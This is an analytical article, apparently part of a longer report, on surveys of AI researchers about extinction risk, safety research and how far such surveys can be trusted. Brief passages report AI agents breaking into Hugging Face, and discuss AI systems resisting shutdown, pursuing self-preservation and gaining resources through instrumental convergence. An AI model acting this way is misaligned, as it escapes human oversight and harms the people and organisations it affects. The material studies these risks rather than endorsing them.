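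Some disagreements would remain even with goodwill on all sides. Some ethicists doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who deeply disagree into a single target for a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups, so a system that looks safer by one measure may be less fair. They want researchers from both fields to study such conflicts together and find out who bears the harm. Those researchers could do this without first agreeing about extinction risk.

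## What surveys of researchers have found

Most researchers don't publicize their views through open letters or interviews, so several teams have surveyed them. Most respondents expect AI to do more good than harm, and most want more safety research. Between two fifths and half, depending on the question, also put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. These answers don't divide neatly among the four positions.

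The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it invited people who had published in six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The first was taken by 738 people between June and August 2022, and the second by 2,778 people in October 2023. The response rates were 17% and 15%.

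In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) argue that asking researchers for predictions hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They asked about attitudes instead, and let people describe their main worry in their own words. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people with AI papers on a preprint server, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Their sample includes scientists in other fields who use AI, and social scientists who study it. Because 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, the survey is weak evidence of opinion inside frontier labs.

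### Support for more safety research

Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. The share who wanted more priority for it was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only some respondents received this question (167, 263 and 1,329 people), so the two-point rise after 2022 could easily be chance. The earlier 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

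The question counted work as safety research only if its main aim was to reduce the risks of AI beyond any reduction that more capable systems would bring anyway. This definition excludes what Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

The definition came with four examples of safety research. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems, and it made no difference to the results. The extra example should have changed some answers if many conference authors thought that work on bias did not belong in AI safety, or that it was the only part worth funding. Adding one example to a list is a weak test, but the result suggests that the dispute over framing matters less to ordinary machine learning researchers than to the people who write about it.

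Respondents were less sure that the work was urgent than that it was important. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may carry out people's requests to the letter and still not give them what they wanted, and asked respondents about this problem. In 2023, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

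That combination resembles the view of the 2009 AAAI panel, which favoured careful study without much urgency. Even so, ratings of the problem's importance, urgency and difficulty had all risen since 2016. People may have given the same answer for different reasons, since some may agree with Andrew Ng that nobody can usefully prepare for machines that do not exist yet, while others may think the problem is too hard for today's researchers to make much progress.

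Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring tractability when they asked whether users of a typical state-of-the-art system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices. Of those who answered, 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. Those who thought it unlikely might still have expected more research to reduce the risk by other means.

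### Extinction and optimism

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The median for the best outcome was 10%, down from 20% in 2016.

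Respondents also received one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the simplest version, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and the median was 5%. Another 655 people estimated the probability for the next 100 years, again with a median of 5%. A third group of 661 estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it. Their median was 10%, although this event is narrower.

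*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer to the simplest version was 16.2%, much higher than the median, so a minority must have given very high probabilities. Across the three versions, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

Other surveys have found both lower and higher levels of concern. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers answered a similar question about HLMI. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of these, 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

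Most respondents who took the risk of extinction seriously were still optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. This group made up about 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48), which is more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

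O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues that found a similar mixture of views. Bao's team used a different method, grouping people by their answers to questions about risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were mainly positive, and only 9.5% were sceptical.

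When the UCL team asked researchers to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When the Office for National Statistics asked the British public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% or 10% chance could still be among the 87% if they expected things to go very well otherwise.

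Average concern about extinction fell slightly between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety published their letters on the dangers of AI, but the publicity evidently did not make researchers more fearful on average. AI Impacts sampled from four more publication venues in 2023, but respondents who had published at the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample, so the change in sample probably does not explain the fall.

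When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Someone might give this answer because they think the risk is negligible, or because they think the public worries about the wrong scenarios.

### The greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. No category received more than 11%. The table gives the seven most common worries and some others relevant to the dispute over framing.

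| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% as a corrective to the safety field's emphasis on long-term and speculative risks. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The figure is partly a result of how they drew their categories, because they counted worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety problems and human disempowerment separately from existential risk. Adding these categories to existential risk gives at most 12%, since some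 answers may have been counted more than once. Not all of those answers were about catastrophe. One respondent, for example, worried about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it was aligned with people's interests.

Even 12% is a small minority, so extinction is not what most of these researchers worry about first. Only 4.5% named bias, which is central to AI ethics research, and women named it twice as often as men (8% against 4%). Anyone who used the 3.4% to argue that existential risk gets too much attention would have to explain why the 4.5% was not an argument against work on discrimination.

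The UCL team also published a short summary, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey doesn't support that answer. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is certain that people will use AI to spread lies might well name misinformation when asked for one worry. That researcher would then count among the 96.6% who did not name existential risk.

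In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents to rate how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations each got 73%, and worsening economic inequality got 71%. Unjust bias ranked just above a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals, with both in the middle of the list. More than 30% of respondents thought even the lowest-ranked scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

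The UCL respondents' views on who should control AI often resembled those of the big labs' critics. A majority thought the technology industry plays too large a role in setting research priorities. Two thirds held that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and more than 65% wanted some restriction on the text and images that companies may use for training. Gebru and colleagues made similar demands in 2023. Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, as LeCun advocates, though O'Donovan and colleagues left respondents to decide what "open source" meant.

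### The pace of development

In a 2023 survey, researchers split almost evenly over whether AI should advance faster or slower. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress (including 5% who chose much slower), 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose faster progress (including 16% who chose much faster).

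In the UCL survey, about four in ten researchers disagreed that people should develop AI "as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). This is compatible with the earlier result, because someone who would like somewhat faster progress can still object to going as fast as possible.

About half of the UCL respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want the fastest possible development. They were also more likely than those who did not think it inevitable to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%).

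Opinion also varied a little with where people worked. Researchers at companies agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, but they were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%).

AAAI surveyed researchers for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, and O'Donovan and colleagues report two of the results. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the part of LeCun's position with the most support among researchers, but the result doesn't show that they think AGI is far off, since adding new methods to the current ones might produce it. When asked to choose between two priorities, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% chose the direct pursuit of AGI. The 77% could have had very different risks in mind.

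### Three rounds with 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study to learn which AI risks 272 experts from around the world consider most important. In a Delphi study, experts first answer separately, then see a summary of the group's answers, usually with some of the reasons behind them, and can revise their own. The organisers repeat this for a planned number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan.

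The procedure suits a subject as broad as AI risk, because a specialist in computer security may know little about labour markets and can learn from someone who does. But the experts' later answers are no longer independent, so if they agree more in the last round than in the first, they may have persuaded one another, or some may have deferred to the majority. The resulting ranking is the considered judgement of a chosen group, and it can't show how common an opinion is among AI researchers at large.

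The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to general-purpose AI developers, regulators, government leaders and standards bodies. They thought users and the general public would suffer most of the harm but had little power to prevent it. Peter Slattery, one of the study's organisers, added that competition gives labs and governments limited incentive to slow down or to invest enough in safety, so laws and treaties may be necessary.

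This connects the lab employees' complaint about competition with the ethics researchers' complaint that the people AI harms have no say in it. If developers can pass most of the harm on to others, competition will push them even harder to neglect it.

### Conference authors and safety specialists

People who work on existential risk give much higher probabilities than conference authors do. In a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, the median estimate of existential risk was 25%. That is five times the median answer to AI Impacts' simplest question about extinction and two and a half times the median answer to its question about loss of control.

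Either specialists' knowledge of the arguments or their reasons for choosing the work could explain the gap, and AI Impacts' results fit either explanation. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. However, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) notes that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People other than specialists therefore take the risk seriously too, and specialists make up a small part of the AI Impacts sample, in which only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the subject.

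A median of 25% is also far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At least half of the attendees gave humanity at least a 75% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, which makes them more like the optimists in the AI Impacts survey than the book's title would suggest.

The difference between 5% and 25% matters more for some decisions than for others. Either figure would justify the $10 billion research programme in the earlier example, so a conference author and a specialist could both support it. They would have more reason to disagree about halting AI development, because a halt would also delay the benefits that most researchers expect. Someone might accept a 5% risk for the sake of those benefits but not a 25% risk.

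*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports an earlier survey of specialists, which a MIRI employee ran in 2021 and 44 people answered. It covered existential catastrophes in general, including ones that fall short of extinction. A commenter on the results compared them with estimates from a conference on global catastrophic risks held around 2008, where attendees had considered only extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. The commenter doubted that the narrower question could explain such a large difference, and suggested that chance and respondents' knowledge of who had sent the survey might have contributed. The same caution applies to comparing the 2021 survey with the 2026 one, because with 44 and 59 respondents, a change in who happened to answer could look like a change in what specialists believe.

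### Surveys before the summer of 2026

The table lists the main results in the order in which people answered. Where only some respondents received a question, it gives the number who did.

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 167 authors from two conferences | Should society give safety research more priority? | 49% said more |
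| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 2019 | 524 authors from two conferences | How likely is an extremely bad outcome from HLMI? | Median 2% |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 263 authors from two conferences | Should society give safety research more priority? | 68% said more |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,329 authors from six venues | Should society give safety research more priority? | 70% said more |
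| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,321 authors from six venues | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 5% |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of preprints | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | 87% said they outweigh or balance them, 9% said the risks are greater |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | 3,718 authors of preprints | What one thing worries you most? | 3.4% named existential risk |
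| AAAI panel | For a 2025 report | 475 respondents | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 chosen experts | Who is most responsible for addressing AI risks? | Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 attendees | How large is the existential risk? | Median 25% |

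Some of these surveys were conducted well before their results were published. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper on risk in March 2026, but their respondents had answered almost two years earlier. Saeri and colleagues published their report in June 2026, using answers from late 2025. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but on 31 October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon" on its blog. The 2023 survey is therefore still the latest in the series with published results.

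All the surveys in the table came before Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way to pause together, and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said in July that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. By September, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was writing that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". Some researchers who answered a survey in 2023 or 2024 may have changed their minds since.

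A later survey may show such a change. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% preferred slower progress. The difference would be striking if similar people had answered similar questions, but judging that requires the new survey's sample and wording. Someone who prefers "somewhat slower" progress worldwide might still oppose stopping the most advanced projects, and a survey that recruited mainly safety researchers would probably find a majority for slowing down even if opinion in the wider field had not changed.

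## How far the surveys can be trusted

Newspapers reported in January 2024 that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The following year, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked in a headline whether researchers were concerned about an existential threat, and answered "Our survey suggests not". Both findings came from surveys of thousands of researchers. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in the questions, and one person could have given answers that support both claims.

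### One researcher and four headlines

A hypothetical machine learning researcher expects AI to do more good than harm. She gives a 60% chance to good long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, 20% to neutral ones and 20% to bad ones, including 5% for human extinction. She worries most about misinformation, because people already use AI to spread it. She also wants society to do more safety research.

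| Question | Her answer | Headline that fits her |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an outcome as bad as extinction? | 5% | Researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity |
| What one thing worries you most? | Misinformation | Only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Yes | 87% say the benefits outweigh or balance the risks |
| Should society give safety research more priority? | Yes | 70% want more safety research |

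Her answers are consistent with one another. A headline misleads when it claims more than the answers support. For instance, Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", although 30% of AI Impacts' respondents had not asked for more of it.

"Wiping out humanity" is also stronger than the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

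The choice of cut-off also affects how the results can be reported. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only 38% gave it at least 10%. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that most researchers take the risk seriously or that most put it below 10%.

### Means and medians

Suppose five researchers put the probability of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 16.2%. AI Impacts got the same median and mean for its simplest extinction question in 2023. If the most worried researcher answered 95% instead of 55%, the mean would rise to 24.2% but the median would stay at 5%.

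The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are. The mean reflects the very high answers some people gave, but few respondents may hold a view close to it.

The difference between the mean and the median also affects claims about trends. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell between 2022 and 2023 as fewer people gave very high answers, but the median did not change. Even the fall in the mean depends on the question, because the mean answer to the simplest extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

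### How wording changes the answers

A survey team can measure a wording effect by giving different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. Because the groups are random, a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

AI Impacts asked in two ways when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. Half of the respondents estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in answers to the first version and 17 years away in answers to the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give them equal weight.

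They found an even larger gap between two descriptions of what machines could do. Respondents asked about machines that outperform people at every *task* gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about machines that could take over every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. However, the questions also differed in other ways. The one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap.

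Answers about extinction varied much less. But the version about a failure to control AI had the highest median, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Its mean was also higher than the general question's, at 19.4% against 16.2%, a gap that chance would seldom produce between groups of this size. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

A study by Karger and colleagues raises a more serious doubt. They showed some college graduates the odds of a few very unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), before asking them to state the risk from AI as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages.

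If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the 5% median would mean very little. Grace doubts that they would. She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and says that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Her second point is a good argument that careless rounding doesn't explain the median, but it is weaker if the lightning example changes what people believe. AI Impacts could test this by showing the example to a random half of its respondents.

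### A forecast that was not a probability

Even when respondents understand a question, a report can misstate their answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" described progress better than "moderate" or "slow".

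That is a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that people with very different beliefs about AI could give the same answer. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another expert who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would give the same answer.

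Some respondents probably missed the distinction. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one experienced forecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can tell from the answers how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected version of the report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The institute's researchers defended the question, saying that they can check the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also said that the report's main findings had other support. titotal accepts that the error affected only one of 18 questions, but would have asked directly for the probability of "rapid" progress and added a second question that the institute could score.

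### The people who did not answer

Around 2012, Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller invited the 100 most-cited people in AI to take a survey. In their letter, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), they warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered. They urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

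No large survey of AI researchers has come close to that standard. In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. About 70% favoured more safety research, which would be 1,945 people if all the respondents had been asked the question. If everyone who didn't answer the survey was against more safety research, the share in favour among those invited would be about 10%. If they were all in favour, it would be about 96%.

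Neither extreme is plausible, but the numbers alone do not rule either out. The usual margin of error reflects only chance variation in who was asked the question. AI Impacts gave the question to 1,329 randomly chosen respondents, so the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way, but it does not account for the people who ignored the survey.

The majority for more safety research would disappear if fewer than about 47% of the people who did not answer supported it, which is 23 points below the support among those who did. That is a large difference, but it is conceivable if people who care about AI's future are much more willing to answer questions about it.

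This problem is worse in the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 replies from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% of the people contacted answered at least one question and 14% reached the end. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested in the survey's questions were probably more likely to reply.

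A low response rate biases a survey's result only if people's reasons for not answering are connected with their opinions. If people ignored the invitation because they were busy, and busy people have the same opinions as everyone else, a small sample can still be accurate.

### What AI Impacts checked

AI Impacts tried to weaken that connection. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It offered $50 to everyone after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate, and it sent at least four reminders.

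Grace also checked whether people gave up when they reached the questions about extinction. She reports that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that 90% of those who saw even the most-skipped ordinary question answered it. She calculates that if the missing people were all among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

Grace and colleagues report that another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, counting them would lower the share giving it at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the median to just below 5%. It is very unlikely that they all would have answered zero, since they could see only the first three pages, and extinction did not come up until the third.

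These checks make it unlikely that the extinction questions drove away enough people to produce the 5% median. They provide much less evidence about the roughly 15,000 people with working addresses who never opened the survey. Most could not have known that it asked about extinction, but some may have recognised AI Impacts or followed the links to its earlier surveys.

AI Impacts compared public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers were also less cited than those who did not answer, and more likely to work in universities.

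Correcting for these differences would probably not change the main result much. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median of 5% for extinction, and seniority made little difference. People who had studied in Asia gave a higher median, 10%, so their underrepresentation may have lowered the overall figure slightly. But the comparison can't show whether researchers who responded hold different opinions from those of the same rank, age, sex and country who didn't.

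Grace's best evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the 5% median is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median. This rules out the simplest version of the charge, that campaigners' answers pulled the median up, but the survey may still have missed researchers who find the subject silly. They have probably not thought about it much either, and may be the least likely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about it.

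If a survey attracts too many people interested in its subject, the effect on the results depends on how much their answers differ from other people's. In the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, probably 41% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. A table in the preprint gives 71% for the first group, which cannot be right because the same paper gives that group a median of 5%. Two numbers in the table appear to be swapped, and 41% also fits the overall result of 38%. If 41% is correct, a sample made up only of people who had thought little would have reduced the overall result from 38% to 34%.

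### The critics and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher expects.

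This objection applies to the question about HLMI's long-run effects, which assumed that HLMI would exist. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction if HLMI is built, but only an even chance that it ever will be, would put the risk from HLMI at 2.5%. The simplest extinction question avoids the objection because it asked about "future AI advances" without assuming HLMI, and its median was also 5%.

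Dietterich declined because of what he thought of the questions, which is evidence of the problem Bostrom and Müller described. Grace knows of a few similar cases. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people why they were declining, and two of the 12 who replied mentioned effects they expected this kind of research to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of other risks. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are far too few to show how common this is.

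Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without explaining how AI would cause it, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Leaving out the mechanism makes the answers hard to interpret, but it probably did not inflate them, because the version of the question that came closest to naming a mechanism, loss of control, had the highest median. Grace points out that half of the respondents rated dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

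Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for not inviting authors from the two leading conferences on AI and ethics. The survey still reached some ethics researchers, since many of them publish at the main machine learning conferences, but it is a poor guide to the views of those who don't. Mitchell had ignored her invitation, and suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. The citation figures suggest she was right about who replied, but they don't suggest that this changed the survey's answers.

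Critics have also pointed to AI Impacts' funders. Scientific American reported that they included Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both connected with the effective altruism movement, which is concerned about existential risk. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any funder. Much of the money raised for the survey also goes to respondents to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that if the team wanted biased results. She also said in the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

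Her reply deals well with the suspicion that funders influenced the answers, especially since AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymous data. But funders can also influence which questions get asked. A funder mainly interested in discrimination might have paid for four precise questions about unfair hiring and one vague question about extinction, and newspaper headlines would then have reported a different number.

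### Asking for probabilities or for worries

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that asking researchers to forecast extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty behind a number. This objection would apply even if every invited researcher had answered.

Some evidence suggests that researchers find these questions difficult. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people, about one in 13, who said that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They also warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting.

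Grace has two replies to the broader objection. First, people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even rough guesses were enough to disprove this. Second, governments have to act on some view of the future, and if nobody asks for forecasts, they have to rely on unstated guesses.

The first reply is convincing, but it supports only the modest conclusion that many researchers do not dismiss the risk. The survey does not establish that the risk is 5%. A headline with one number hides uncertainty, but the survey itself recorded a good deal of it. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes.

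Asking respondents for their worries has drawbacks too, because someone who can name only one must leave out the rest, and a researcher must then interpret the answer. At UCL, one researcher did most of the sorting, and she acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. She also found that people who wrote about misuse seldom said what kind they meant. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example, an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", could just as well have gone under "malicious use", and the respondent might have meant anything from spam to an engineered virus.

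The two kinds of question are useful for different decisions. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs some idea of how likely it is, which a list of worries doesn't give. A university deciding what to teach its AI students would learn more from the worries. AI Impacts' probabilities can't show whether extinction is what researchers most want to prevent. Asking the same people both questions could show how common the imagined researcher's combination of views is.

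### From agreement to action

Respondents can agree in a survey that a problem matters without giving anything up. AI Impacts asked whether society should give safety research more priority, but not what should get less, or whether respondents would change their own work. Someone can sincerely want more safety research and expect other people to do it. The UCL team asked how governments should change their funding for various areas of AI, and found strong support for health care and education, but this question was also about what others should do.

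Respondents' answers suggest that agreement only weakly predicts action. AI Impacts' respondents, for example, rated Russell's problem as important but not as more valuable to work on today than other problems. Publications fit this pattern too. Silva and Oduro classed only 6.4% of the conference papers from 2025 as safety research, two years after 70% of AI Impacts' respondents had asked for more of it. The two figures are compatible, because anyone who wanted "more" when the share was 1% could have been satisfied with 2%.

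Support for safety research and the number of safety papers have both risen over the past decade, but the people who expressed support may not have written the papers. New researchers may have entered the field, or funders may have paid for work that existing researchers were already willing to do. To find out, a survey team would have to ask respondents for permission to follow their later papers and grant applications, then compare those who wanted more safety research with those who did not. A simpler test would be to ask each respondent to divide a fixed research budget between safety and other work.

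## Evidence on urgency: timelines, autonomy and familiarity with the arguments

Knowing how many researchers worry about AI doesn't explain why the others don't. The others may never have studied the arguments, in which case a good explanation might change many minds. Or both sides may know the arguments but disagree about facts, such as how soon AI could take over AI research and whether it will pursue aims that nobody gave it. That disagreement may last until events settle it.

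### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two thirds of them academics. Field used a language model to extract objections to safety concerns from another researcher's 42 interviews, then turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

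| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
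| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Respondents who thought the risks were overstated were more likely to expect AI to remain a tool and to trust that it could be switched off. Field calls this seeing AI as a controllable tool, and people with this view also wanted AGI sooner. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

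These are tendencies, and many respondents must have mixed the two views. Field's chart of linked beliefs joins any two statements with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is modest. The averages for safety researchers are also unreliable because they probably come from only seven people, since each one is a whole number divided by seven.

In the headline result, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results), but 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both (77 + 42 − 100). They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an attack people carry out with AI's help. The 78% figure therefore doesn't measure how many researchers think work on AGI is urgent.

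### Whether familiarity causes concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Whatever its goal, an AI will usually achieve more of it if it stays switched on and has more money, computing power or access. The argument that a superintelligence could endanger people without hating them depends on this idea.

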